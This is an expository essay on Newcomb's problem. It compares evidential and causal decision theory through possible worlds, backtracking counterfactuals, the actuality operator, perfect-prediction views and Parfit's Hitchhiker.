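# Newcomb's problem and what an agent can know about the actual world

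## Newcomb's problem and the question of the actual world

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever money is in the boxes she takes. Before she entered the room, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has a very good record, and the agent knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

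Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which choice it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking only the opaque one.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) sets out conditions that writers on the problem seldom state in full. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. Nobody can alter the opaque box after the predictor has filled it or left it empty. The agent starts deliberating only after that, with as much time as she likes, and she may reverse any opinion she held earlier. She cares only about the money from this one occasion, so she has no reason to build a reputation. The order of events is especially important because, if she could deliberate before the predictor acted,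 her thoughts might influence the prediction, and one-boxing could then help bring about the million through ordinary causation.

### Four possible worlds

The choice and the prediction can combine in four ways, and it helps to treat each combination as a possible world, a complete way that things could be. *Possible Worlds*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a woman named Anne at her desk. Her desk is part of a larger situation, her house, which is part of a city, a continent and a solar system. The series ends with the situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. But the side that lost a battle might have won it, and a species that survived might have died out. Each complete alternative is another possible world, and only one world is actual.

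For Newcomb's problem, it is enough to describe a world by how many boxes the agent takes and how many the predictor expected her to take. The names below give these two numbers in that order, so W21 is the world where she takes two boxes after a prediction that she would take one.

| World | Boxes she takes | Boxes predicted | In the opaque box | She receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W11 | one | one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
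| W12 | one | two | $0 | $0 |
| W21 | two | one | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| W22 | two | two | $0 | $1,000 |

Strictly, each row covers countless worlds that differ in the weather or the colour of the boxes, but none of those differences changes what the agent receives. The predictor is right in W11 and W22 and wrong in W12 and W21. By the time the agent starts to deliberate, the opaque box already either holds the million, in which case the actual world is W11 or W21, or is empty, in which case it is W12 or W22. She cannot tell whether the box is empty.

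### The arguments for one box and for two

The case for one-boxing rests on past outcomes. People who took one box have almost always left with $1,000,000, and people who took both have almost always left with $1,000. An agent who wants money should want to be in the first group, and it seems to be up to her whether she is. In effect she compares W11 with W22, because the other two worlds come about only when the predictor is wrong, which rarely happens.

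Two-boxers argue that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so she gets them whichever choice she makes, and that she controls only whether she also gets the $1,000 in plain view. If the opaque box is full, her alternatives are W11 and W21. If it is empty, they are W12 and W22. In both cases, taking the second box gets her $1,000 more.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* strengthens this argument by adding a friend who helped to fill the boxes. The friend knows what is in the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, since taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. The agent therefore knows the advice before she sees the signal, and she could follow it even if she had no such friend. People who decide under uncertainty usually don't know what a fully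 informed adviser would tell them, but this agent does, even though she doesn't know what the opaque box contains in the actual world.

One-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up rich. Schwarz reports the two-boxers' answer that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. The successful one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and the unlucky two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. The analogy is slightly flawed, because the predictor in effect makes people rich according to the choice it expects from them, and airlines don't. Causal decision theorists can grant this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they can accept that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold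 that the act of one-boxing is irrational.

Both camps accept the same table of worlds. They disagree about which rows an agent should set side by side.

### The two calculations

Decision theorists compare options by expected utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If the agent values each extra dollar equally, dollars can stand in for utility. The two main theories differ over which probabilities to use.

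Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance is the best news about the outcome. The relevant probability is therefore that of a prediction given the act: how likely the agent would think a forecast of one-boxing, say, on the assumption that she one-boxes. Take a predictor who is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Then:

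EDT value of one-boxing = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

EDT value of two-boxing = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has the higher value even if the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. For a predictor of accuracy R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever R is above 0.5005. This threshold depends on the ratio between the two prizes. It would rise to 0.55 if the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one.

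Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Her act has no effect on a forecast that already exists, so the agent uses one probability for the forecast whichever act she is evaluating. Let p be her probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing:

CDT value of one-boxing = p × $1,000,000

CDT value of two-boxing = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

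If p is 1%, the CDT values of one-boxing and two-boxing are $10,000 and $11,000. If p is 99%, they are $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every p and every predictor accuracy R. EDT favors one-boxing once R exceeds 0.5005, so the two theories conflict above that point. Nozick expected people to feel the conflict only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and he presumed that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this and thinks many people would take one box, since the EDT values at 60% are still $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing.

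The 90% in the EDT calculation has to be the agent's own probability, given everything she knows about herself. Neal uses a vignette that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019 to illustrate how a story can break this condition. An oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before she chooses that Cassandra left the opaque box empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She is effectively in the same position as an agent who can see the contents, and advocates of EDT and CDT widely agree that such an agent should take both boxes.

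That agreement has an awkward consequence for EDT, which Schwarz sets as an exercise. In it, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. If the fee is instead $100,000 and the predictor is 90% accurate, an agent who pays will go on to one-box and can expect $900,000 less the fee, or $800,000. If she refuses, she will see the contents and take both boxes whatever she sees. She can then expect only $101,000, provided the predictor is equally good at foreseeing that choice. So under EDT she should pay a large sum to avoid learning a fact about the actual world, while under CDT she should pay nothing because she would take both boxes anyway.

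### Counterfactuals, "actually" and rigid descriptions

One formulation of CDT makes its dependence on suppositions explicit. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something were so, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". The if-clause is usually false, but it need not be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), someone reasons that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing, and concludes that he took it. Counterfactuals therefore suit the agent in Newcomb's problem, who does not yet know whether she will take both boxes when she asks what would happen if she did.

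Stalnaker's proposal yields the CDT figures in one step. The agent's act does not cause the forecast, so on his view the probability of the counterfactual "if she were to take both boxes, the predictor would have forecast one-boxing" is the probability that the predictor did forecast one-boxing. This step assumes that the forecast would stay the same if the act changed, much as anyone who accepts the sentence about the match assumes that there was oxygen in the room.

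Inside a supposition, the word "actually" can refer back to the actual world. Glazier (2025), in *The Contingency of Actuality*, gives the example "the weather could have been nicer than it actually is". The speaker is comparing the weather in another possible world with the weather in this one. Without the reference back to this world, the sentence would be about weather that is nicer than itself. Logicians call "actually" in this use the actuality operator. On the usual definition, "actually p" is true in a given world if and only if p is true in the actual world. So if it is raining in the actual world, "actually, it is raining" is true in every possible world, including those where it is dry.

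Most philosophers accept that result, which turns an accidental truth into a necessary one. Glazier rejects it for the ordinary notion of actuality. He argues, for example, that if a man was poor yesterday and is rich today, then yesterday he was actually poor. What is actual has therefore been otherwise, and since whatever has been the case must be possible, what is actual could be otherwise. Glazier allows that a logician may stipulate a technical operator that behaves in the standard way, and Newcomb's problem needs only that operator.

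The same idea applies to descriptions of things. A description is rigid if it picks out the same thing in every world under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives a familiar example of a non-rigid description, "the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon". It picks out Venus, but might have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus. "The object that is actually the brightest" is tied to the actual world, so it picks out Venus even when the speaker is imagining the dust. Similarly, for the opaque box, "the sum in the box" picks out $1,000,000 in W11 and $0 in W22. But if W22 is the actual world, "the sum that is actually in the box" picks out $0 even while the agent is thinking about W11.

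### What the agent is trying to suppose

Let W22 be the actual world. The opaque box is empty and the agent will take both boxes, but she doesn't know either fact yet. She does know that the world she is in is the actual one. While deliberating, she supposes that she takes only the opaque box. In the world she supposes, the predictor has also made a prediction, and a woman standing in front of two boxes, thinking the same thoughts, would also say "this is the actual world."

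Lewis held that "actual" works like "here" or "now" and refers to whichever world the speaker is in. On his account, both women speak truly, each about her own world, and the agent could truly say the same sentence in any of the four rows. She can take home only the money in the actual boxes, but her certainty that this is the actual world does not tell her which row she is in. This difficulty does not depend on Lewis's further belief that other possible worlds are as real as this one.

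It also leaves open which non-actual world she should be thinking about. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that an agent should judge an option by worlds where she takes it and every fact that her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. Starting from W22, this leads to W12, where the box is still empty and she gets nothing. The forum post *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* argues that only one of the agent's alternatives is factual and people construct the others, so they don't have to give those others the same past. On this view, the most natural way to keep a constructed world consistent is to adjust its past to fit the choice. Starting from W22, this leads to W11, where the predictor foresaw one box and she gets $1,000,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better than one-boxing on Kment's comparison and $999,000 worse on the post's.

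The first of three easily confused questions is whether the agent can coherently suppose a world that contains a prediction but is not the actual world. The supposition can be false and still be coherent, since people can reason about what would have happened if they had struck a match. A supposition that contradicts the terms of the problem is more troublesome. W12 and W21, where the prediction is wrong, would contradict those terms if the predictor were infallible instead of very reliable.

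While she is supposing, her state of knowledge consists of the worlds she cannot rule out and the probabilities she gives them. All four rows seem to belong among those worlds, even though the contents of the box have already excluded two. Letting her reason from the actual contents would give her information that the problem withholds. But she does know that the box has some definite contents, and a model of her knowledge should represent that too.

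A two-boxer could argue that two-boxing follows once the agent adds that her own world is the actual one. The agent would reason that the actual box holds a definite sum, that her choice cannot change it, and that taking both boxes gets her that sum plus $1,000. A one-boxer can answer that the agent in W11 has all the same premises available, including "this is the actual world", and gets $1,000,000 because she did not act on them.

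## What stays fixed when the agent supposes a different choice

On the account that Stalnaker and Lewis developed, "If I struck the match, it would light" is true if the match lights in the nearest world where the speaker strikes it, meaning the one that otherwise most resembles the actual world. The match doesn't have to light in every world where the speaker strikes it, since in some of them it is wet.

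In *Contingent free choice*, the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny (2019) writes this account as a function f. Given a world w and a supposition A, f(w, A) is the nearest world to w in which A is true. "If A were so, Q would be so" is true in w exactly when Q is true in f(w, A). If A is true in w, then f(w, A) = w, because no world is nearer to w than w itself. So if an agent in fact takes one box, the nearest world in which she takes one box is her own, and people can disagree only about what would happen if she took both.

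No world in which the agent chooses differently matches the actual one in both of the respects that seem to matter, the contents of the opaque box and the accuracy of the prediction. If the actual world is W11, she takes one box and the predictor expected it. When she supposes that she takes both, she can hold fixed the million in the opaque box, which makes the prediction wrong (W21), or hold fixed the prediction's accuracy, which empties the box (W22). If the actual world is W22 and she supposes that she takes one box, she can hold fixed the empty box, which makes the prediction wrong (W12), or hold fixed the prediction's accuracy, which puts the million in the box (W11).

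| Actual world | What she gets | What she supposes | Same contents | Prediction still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W11 | $1,000,000 | taking both boxes | W21: $1,001,000 | W22: $1,000 |
| W22 | $1,000 | taking one box | W12: $0 | W11: $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead if the agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, and one-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead if she keeps the prediction correct. These differences are the same whether the box is actually full or empty, so she can use either method without knowing which it is. Her ignorance about the box therefore gives her no reason to prefer one method over the other.

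The two methods give different results only when the predictor was in fact right. If W21 is actual, both lead to W11, because it is the one-boxing world with the same contents and also the one with a correct prediction. If W12 is actual, both lead to W22. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in these two cases, but the agent thinks them very unlikely.

### Ordinary and backtracking counterfactuals

Keeping the prediction right requires a backtracking counterfactual, which says that if the agent chose differently now, something earlier would have been different. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) gives the example of Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. The backtracking argument is that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would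 help.

Lewis accepts both lines of reasoning, though not both at once. He argues that counterfactuals are vague and that context determines how speakers resolve the vagueness. Speakers normally hold the past fixed, so that if Jim asked, he would somehow have overcome his pride despite the quarrel. When someone makes a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to a reading that gives it a chance of being true, and they switch back once the argument is over. The phrase "would have to have been" is a typical sign of the switch.

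Lewis's simple rule for the normal reading is to consider worlds that are exactly like the actual one until shortly before the supposed event, then go through a brief transition that brings the event about, and afterwards follow the actual laws of nature. The transition is needed because, for example, a match lying a foot from the striking surface takes time to reach it. In Newcomb's problem, the transition can begin after the predictor has left, so the rule keeps the contents of the box as they actually are.

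Lewis thought the rule too rigid to be a full analysis, since it rules out time travel and precognition by stipulation. But Newcomb's predictor does not see the future directly, so the problem is not an exception of that kind. In the example of Jim, Lewis returns to the normal reading to evaluate a choice. He concludes that Jim loses nothing by being too proud to ask, because asking would be useless.

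### Gibbard and Harper's formula

The first detailed version of CDT, from 1978, builds on Stalnaker's proposal. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, define the expected utility of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. V(O) is the value of O to the agent, and A □→ O is the counterfactual "if I were to do A, O would result". P is her probability that this counterfactual is true.

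They add a condition for causal independence. A state S is causally independent of the choice between acts A and B if and only if

(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S)

Under this condition, S would obtain if the agent did A exactly when it would obtain if she did B. Gibbard and Harper take the condition to hold for M, the state in which the opaque box contains the million. The counterfactuals "if I were to take one box, M would obtain" and "if I were to take both boxes, M would obtain" then have the same probability, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing.

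The formula alone does not require this result. If the agent backtracks and is certain that the predictor would have foreseen any choice, the first counterfactual has probability 1 and the second has probability 0. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. M also fails the condition for causal independence, even though the agent has no influence on the box. The condition therefore correctly identifies causal independence only if its counterfactuals do not backtrack.

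J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the formula also assumes that for every act there is a definite outcome that would result. Suppose someone charges $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero. This terrible bet then has an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty as long as the box's contents stay fixed, since the box actually holds a definite sum.

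### Horgan's case for backtracking

Terence Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, accepted Lewis's distinction but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if context determines the right reading, then the backtracking reading is the right one in Newcomb's problem.

In *Against Newcomb*, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) traces how Horgan supported this over several essays. Horgan's central notion is act-independent knowledge, or knowledge the agent has without relying on any evidence about which act she will perform. She knows in this way that her choice will very probably match the prediction, so she can treat W12 and W21 as negligible before she has any idea what she will do. That leaves W11 and W22, and she prefers W11.

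Horgan also described the dispute in terms of the agent's power, assuming the predictor is certain to be right. A two-boxer reasons that she has the power to bring about either one of W11 and W21 or one of W12 and W22. In each pair, the better world is the one where she takes both boxes. A one-boxer reasons that she already knows her choice will match the prediction, so she lacks the power to falsify it and can bring about only W11 or W22.

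The second argument's step from "I will not falsify the prediction" to "I cannot" is doubtful. If W22 is actual, the box is empty and nothing prevents the agent from taking only that box. A one-boxer has to explain why her certainty that she won't do this should count as an inability.

thiagovscoelho objects that act-independent knowledge of a match is impossible. The agent could infer a match from the prediction and her act together, but then she would be relying on evidence about her act. She could also infer it from a mechanism that links the two. If that mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no decision to make, and if it leaves the choice open, she cannot be sure of a match in advance. This seems too strict. Someone who watched a clerk photocopy a letter and seal both sheets can know that they match without having read either. A long record of correct predictions, including predictions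 about people who deliberated carefully, can support the same kind of confidence.

Horgan became less confident in his conclusion. He still held that an agent may rationally disregard the worlds where the predictor is wrong, but he could not show that she must. He eventually called Newcomb's problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which the principles of expected utility and dominance (choose the option that is better whatever the facts are) conflict even though both are part of rationality.

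### How causal theorists reply

Causal theorists can accept that backtracking counterfactuals can be true, but they usually reply that an agent should not decide by them. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis gives an example about his cat, Bruce. Suppose that stroking Bruce has no influence on his purring, but that Lewis would stroke him only when in a mood that makes Bruce purr by emotional telepathy. "If I stroke Bruce, he purrs" is then true on a backtracking reading, but it would be a mistake to conclude that stroking causes purring. Lewis therefore excludes such counterfactuals from those that express causal dependence on an act, and he thinks we can pick out the right ones without already using the notion of cause.

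Others settle the matter by definition. Gallow explains that Brian Skyrms, another founder of CDT, stipulated counterfactuals that hold fixed everything outside the agent's influence, whether or not English works that way. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that Gibbard and Harper can make a similar stipulation but doubts that it fits ordinary speech. For example, someone known to insist on eight hours' sleep can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten, even though getting up at six can't affect when he went to bed.

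A stipulation makes CDT precise, but it gives Horgan no reason to decide by the stipulated conditionals. *Two-boxing is irrational* develops this objection by arguing that an aim that can be stated only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if that aim leads to a plainer one that the act fulfils. In its example, a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. If he believes the rival would have made $1 million, he acquires the plainer aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000.

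An agent who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty. Her aim of getting more than she would by one-boxing therefore becomes the aim of getting more than nothing. But all her evidence indicates that people who take one box get $1,000,000, so this aim gives her no reason to prefer two boxes. A two-boxer can answer that the evidence concerns people whose opaque box was full, while hers is empty. She can also reject the principle about aims, since caring about how an act compares with the alternatives looks like an ordinary part of choosing.

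Most writers in this debate assume that an agent who accepts the backtracking counterfactuals should take one box. The philosopher John Martin Fischer denied this, claiming that a two-boxer can accept these counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls Fischer's argument ingenious but maintains that it fails.

### Predictions that are right in every possible world

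Fourny traces the two readings to two conceptions of free choice. Under what he calls independent free choice, everything outside the future that a decision can affect would have been the same if the agent had decided differently. For any fact Q outside that future and any available choice A, Q is true exactly when "if A, then Q" is true. Under contingent free choice, the prediction is correct in every possible world, and the agent is free because she chooses otherwise in at least one of them.

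Write A1 and A2 for taking one box and two, P1 and P2 for the corresponding predictions, and > for the counterfactual "if". A one-boxer in W11 who accepts contingent free choice holds that

A1 and P1 and (A2 > P2)

She takes one box, the predictor foresaw it, and if she had taken two, the predictor would have foreseen that. A two-boxer in W22 who accepts independent free choice holds that

A2 and P2 and (A1 > P2)

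If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected two. Fourny considers both agents rational because each maximises her utility given her own assumption.

This approach grew out of the work of the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who calls a prediction that is right in all possible worlds an "essential prediction". In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) emphasise that the prediction depends on the choice counterfactually and not causally. They compare the agent to a firm that moves first in a market and accounts for how a competitor will respond. In Newcomb's problem the "response" is in the past, because the predictor has already acted on its prediction of her choice.

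The same reasoning applies to games between people. In one, Peter can stop, which leaves both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or take 2 for herself and leave him with −1. In standard game theory, Mary would take the 2, so Peter stops. A Mary who reasons as Dupuy proposes thinks that if she were to take the 2, Peter would have foreseen it and stopped, and she would never have had the opportunity. She therefore cooperates, and Peter, who foresees this, trusts her. In a later paper, *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017), the players need only believe that they would predict each other correctly in every world. The belief can guide their choices even if it is false.

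The agent in the standard Newcomb's problem knows only the predictor's record, which in Fourny's version is 1,000 correct predictions in 1,000 games. That record covers choices people actually made, so it does not show what the predictor would have forecast if the same people had chosen differently. If the predictor can err at all, W12 is a possible world, and it shares W22's entire past up to the moment of choice. Fourny follows Lewis in counting worlds as nearer the more of space and time they share. By that measure, W12 is the nearest one-boxing world to W22, however unlikely the predictor's mistakes are. W11 is the nearest only if W12 is not a possible world or if nearness depends on something besides overlap.

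Dorst (2013) argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that an agent who thought the predictor was wrong in many nearby worlds could hardly be confident that it is right in her own, since she might be in any of them. So if she is confident in the predictor, she should take it to be right in nearly all nearby worlds. On this view, whether she took one box or two, the predictor would have expected that choice. Gibbard and Harper's condition requires the prediction to be the same in both cases, so Dorst concludes that the condition is wrong and that their formula recommends one-boxing when the predictor is reliable enough.

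His argument confuses how near a world is with how probable it is. Someone can be almost certain that a barometer agrees with the weather and still accept that if she pushed the needle, the weather would stay the same. The world where she pushes it is very like the actual one, but she gives it little probability because she doesn't expect to push it. Similarly, the agent can think that W12 is near W22 but very improbable.

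Dorst separately argues that the condition confuses causal with other kinds of dependence. Whether he was a year away from going to the zoo a year ago depends on whether he goes today, though nothing he does now affects last year. Lewis can exclude this example without mentioning backtracking, because he requires the two events to be wholly distinct, and being a year away from a visit is not distinct from the visit. But a prediction is distinct from the choice it concerns, so Lewis needs his ban on backtracking to exclude that case.

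### Different pasts without backward causation

In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, Chris Leong argues that the agent's choice doesn't change the contents of the box retroactively, even if the contents would have been different had the agent chosen differently. According to Leong, people who infer backwards causation confuse how they construct a counterfactual world with what happens in it.

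Leong begins with a student who must decide whether to study for an exam. She reasons that in a deterministic universe the result is already fixed, so studying is pointless. Leong distinguishes two views of her situation. In "raw reality" there is one choice and one result, both fixed, and the result is fixed partly because the choice is. In "augmented reality", people add non-actual worlds so they can compare options. The fixed result in raw reality does not limit the results in those added worlds, so she may well fail in the actual world and pass in the world where she studies.

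The student's alternatives differ in their futures, and Leong allows Newcomb's alternatives to differ in their pasts as well. Changing only the final decision produces a world in which a person inclined to go left all along magically goes right. Repairing that world requires working backwards to give the person a history that leads to going right. The construction works backwards, but within the finished world causes still come before their effects. The predictor studies a woman disposed to one-box, forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, and she then takes it. If someone defines backward causation so that a different past is enough, Leong would concede the label and ask why it matters.

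The argument answers the charge of backward causation, and it works equally well for Fourny and Dupuy. It is a weaker reason to choose W11 over W12. Leong appeals to consistency, but he admits he has no complete theory of counterfactuals, and Lewis's brief transition can also give a person a reason to change her mind. If the predictor can make mistakes, a late change of mind that it failed to foresee is consistent. Determinism makes that harder, because a different choice then requires either a different distant past or a violation of the actual laws.

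### Testing the readings on other choices

A defender of either reading needs support for it from outside Newcomb's problem, since otherwise she could simply choose the reading that yields the answer she wants. English usage doesn't support one over the other, because speakers accept both kinds of counterfactual. Lewis hoped that a general measure of similarity between worlds would favour a fixed past without any special rule. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that this measure often fails to do so, even in everyday cases that involve thermodynamically irreversible processes.

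Decisions without a predictor are more helpful. In the 2019 blog post *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz, a two-boxer, considers someone who is afraid of heights and stays away from a cliff edge. A backtracking speaker might say that if he had gone to the edge, he would not have been afraid. A world where he stands there calmly may well be better than one where he stays away in fear. But telling him to go would still be bad advice, because he cannot get rid of his fear by walking to the edge.

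Holding his motives fixed also causes trouble. In the nearest world where he walks to the edge, he does so because of some glitch in his brain, and presumably then turns round and seeks medical advice. That isn't what he wants to know about either. Schwarz finds no satisfactory answer, so it remains open how much of the agent's psychology belongs to the past that causal theorists tell him to hold fixed.

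Lewis argues against backtracking with a different decision, in which smoking is harmless but an inherited condition both causes lung disease and inclines people to smoke. A smoker who backtracks could say that if she abstained, she would not have had the condition. Lewis compares abstaining for that reason to playing the ostrich, because it would spare her the bad news without changing her lungs. This judgement supports holding the past fixed without assuming anything about Newcomb's boxes, although a committed advocate of EDT might dispute it.

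One-boxers can accept both verdicts if they backtrack only over facts that the agent does not know. The man at the cliff knows that he is afraid, so his fear stays fixed. The smoker knows that she has the urge to smoke, and if the condition works only through that urge, she learns nothing more about her lungs by abstaining. Lewis objects that people do not always know their own desires before they act. When they do, this restricted backtracking gives the same verdict as the causal theorist, and it still favours one box when the contents are hidden.

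If an agent must hold fixed whatever she knows, Fourny and Dupuy's argument for cooperating fails. When Mary's turn comes, she knows that Peter has already trusted her, so she can no longer suppose that he would have stopped. In Newcomb's problem, this restriction narrows the dispute to the contents of the opaque box. The causal theorist holds them fixed because they are actual, whether or not the agent knows what they are, while a one-boxer who accepts the restriction lets them vary until the agent knows.

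## Supposing a wrong prediction when the predictor cannot be wrong

An infallible predictor leaves the agent with two possible worlds instead of four, because W12 and W21, where the prediction is wrong, contradict the description of the problem. She can still suppose that she takes one box (W11) or both (W22), since both worlds fit the description. But two-boxers ask her to suppose a different choice while keeping the contents of the box fixed. If W22 is actual, she must then suppose that she takes one box and finds it empty, which means supposing that a predictor who cannot err has erred.

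How bad this is depends on what "infallible" means. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Arif Ahmed calls a predictor infallible if it is certain to be correct in the actual world. W12 then has probability zero but may still be a possible world, just as a dart can land on an exact point even though the probability of hitting that point is zero. Dupuy's stronger "essential prediction" must be right in every possible world, so W12 isn't a possible world.

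### Logic, probability and counterfactuals

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule called the principle of explosion. Suppose the agent takes one box and the predictor expected her to take two. Because the predictor is infallible, it must have expected her to take one, and so did not expect two. The supposition therefore implies both that the predictor expected two boxes and that it did not. If it expected two boxes, then either it expected two boxes or the opaque box holds a billion dollars. But it did not expect two boxes, so the opaque box holds a billion dollars. The same steps would prove that the box is empty, so the agent cannot use the supposition to find out what she would get.

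In probability theory, the probability of X given Y is

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

If Y is "she takes one box and it is empty", then P(Y) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. EDT avoids this because it conditions only on the choice. CDT also avoids it, because it multiplies the payoff in W12 by the agent's unconditional probability that the box is empty. CDT's calculation is therefore well defined, but it uses a payoff from a world that the problem excludes.

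The nearest-world account of counterfactuals has a different defect. If A holds in no possible world, Lewis and Stalnaker count "if A were so, Q would be so" as true whatever Q is. "If I took one box and the infallible predictor had expected two, I would get nothing" is then true, and so is the same sentence with "$1,000,000" in place of "nothing". In Gibbard and Harper's formula, every counterfactual with an impossible if-clause would have probability 1, so the formula would add up the four payoffs. Any impossible option would have an expected value of $2,002,000, which is more than anyone can win.

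### Parfit's Hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem, both choices are consistent with everything the agent has seen, but this is not so in Parfit's Hitchhiker. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent dying in a desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing, so under both CDT and EDT she should keep the money. If she can foresee this in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

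In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong makes the driver a perfect predictor and sets the payment at 50 and the cost of staying in the desert at 1,000,000. Leong wants to ask whether it is rational to be an agent who never pays in town. But a perfect driver would never bring such an agent to town, so the situation is contradictory, and by the principle of explosion every answer to the question is provable.

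Leong contrasts the perfect driver with one who makes a rare mistake. Someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, the driver picks up the hitchhiker whatever she will do, and otherwise the driver judges perfectly. Suppose the number was 120 and the driver left a never-payer behind. We can easily imagine that the number had been 1, in which case she would have reached town and kept her money. Only the fallible driver allows a coherent story in which a never-payer is in town, even though the incentives are nearly the same with both drivers. A never-payer can expect to lose 999,900 with the fallible driver and 1,000,000 with the perfect one, while an agent who always pays loses 50 with either.

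This suggests treating a perfect predictor as one who errs very rarely. Leong objects that agents may reasonably want to act differently towards a perfect predictor than towards one with a tiny error rate. But Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that anyone who thinks infallibility makes a difference is being irrational and has fallen for a well-documented cognitive illusion.

The usual calculations for Newcomb's problem support Ahmed, since neither EDT nor CDT changes its recommendation when the predictor goes from 99.99% accurate to infallible. At 99.99% accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at $999,900 and two-boxing at $1,100. With an infallible predictor, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing in both cases.

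Replacing a perfect predictor with a nearly perfect one can still misdescribe an agent. A hitchhiker might pay drivers who cannot mispredict her and refuse to pay all others. She may be foolish, but a perfect driver has to predict her correctly. Someone who reasoned from the nearly perfect driver would conclude that she refuses, but she pays the perfect one.

### Asking for a response to an impossible input

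Leong's own repair separates the situation from the information that represents it. The hitchhiker might be at one of three stages: in the desert at the start, in town after the driver has predicted that she will pay, or still in the desert after the driver has predicted that she will refuse. Leong describes each stage as a "world model with holes", which leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions. One procedure turns each model's own sequence of observations into a label, say 1, 2 or 3. A second procedure, the hitchhiker's way of deciding, turns the label into an action.

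The label for "in town" exists whether or not this hitchhiker could ever be there. If her rule is never to pay, it returns "don't pay" when given that label. The driver can work this out and leave her in the desert. Nobody has to describe a world in which a driver who predicts perfectly has taken a hitchhiker who never pays into town. In Leong's terms, it is meaningful to ask what an agent would do given an impossible input, even though it is meaningless to ask what she would do in an impossible situation. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, already does something very similar.

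One could reply that if the input represents an impossible situation, working out the agent's response to it is still a way of reasoning about that situation. That seems right, and Leong can accept it, because the method needs only the agent's response, not an account of what else would be true in the impossible world. Leong concedes that the method offers few hints for handling suppositions such as a different thousandth digit of pi.

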